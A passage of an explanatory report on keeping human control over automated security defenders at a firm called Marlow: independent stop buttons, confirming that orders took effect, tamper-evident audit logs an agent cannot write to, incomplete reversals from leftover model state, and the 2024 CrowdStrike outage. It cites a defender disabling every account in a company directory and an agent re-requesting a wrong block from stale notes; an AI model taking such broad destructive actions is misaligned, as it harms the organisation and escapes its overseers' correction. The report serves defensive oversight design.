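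The stop button can't depend on anything the defender can disable. In the demonstration where Microsoft Defender disabled every account in a company's directory, a stop button that required one of those accounts would have been useless. Marlow could use a separate mobile connection and an account outside the company directory, and keep the instructions on paper.

The control should also confirm that it worked. Rice and colleagues built a supervising program that ordered CAGE 4 defenders to restore compromised machines. The simulator ignored any order that arrived while a defender was busy, and gave no error. Only 60.5% of orders to the defender KEEP and 35.8% of orders to its rival took effect. For the first month of their study, the researchers sent orders without checking whether they took effect, and drew conclusions that later weakened or did not hold up. An analyst who presses "stop"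 during an outage would find it harder than they did to notice that nothing happened.

Undoing the damage requires a record of every change. For each action, Marlow needs the old setting, the new one, the evidence, who could have written that evidence, who approved the action and when it expires. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes storing such records where the agent can't write. Each record would include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that anyone checking the log could detect an altered or missing entry. The paper cites a study which found that existing agents' logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so staff couldn't use them to establish the order of events.

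Staff should reverse individual actions where they can. Restoring the whole firewall to its state at 9:00 would remove a mistaken block, but it would also delete a rule that an analyst added at 11:00 to stop a real intruder.

A reversal can also be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on language models in which researchers cancelled part of a session but the server kept some of the model's cached working state. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover state changed a later decision it shouldn't have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The same problem could arise at Marlow if staff unblock the payment provider but leave the false diagnosis in the agent's saved notes. The agent may read it again an hour later and request the same block.

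### When reversal needs hands on each machine

The accidental CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how slow undoing a change can be, even when the cause is known almost at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its security software on Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

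CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but most of the crashed ones couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Somebody usually had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

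Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million devices would take about 2.1 million hours. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, so the real figure may have been lower.

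The company had tested this type of update less thoroughly than changes to the software itself, and it sent the faulty update to all its customers at once. Afterwards it said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Sending the update to a thousand computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

Three people would need almost 17 hours to repair all of Marlow's computers by hand at 15 minutes each, provided they had the recovery keys and could get to every machine. Marlow can shorten this by storing each isolation's expiry time on the isolated computer, so that it can reconnect without an order from the network. That wouldn't help computers that can't start, for which Marlow needs printed recovery keys, a remote-management connection that works when Windows doesn't, and a rehearsal on a few real machines, including the one in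 the warehouse.
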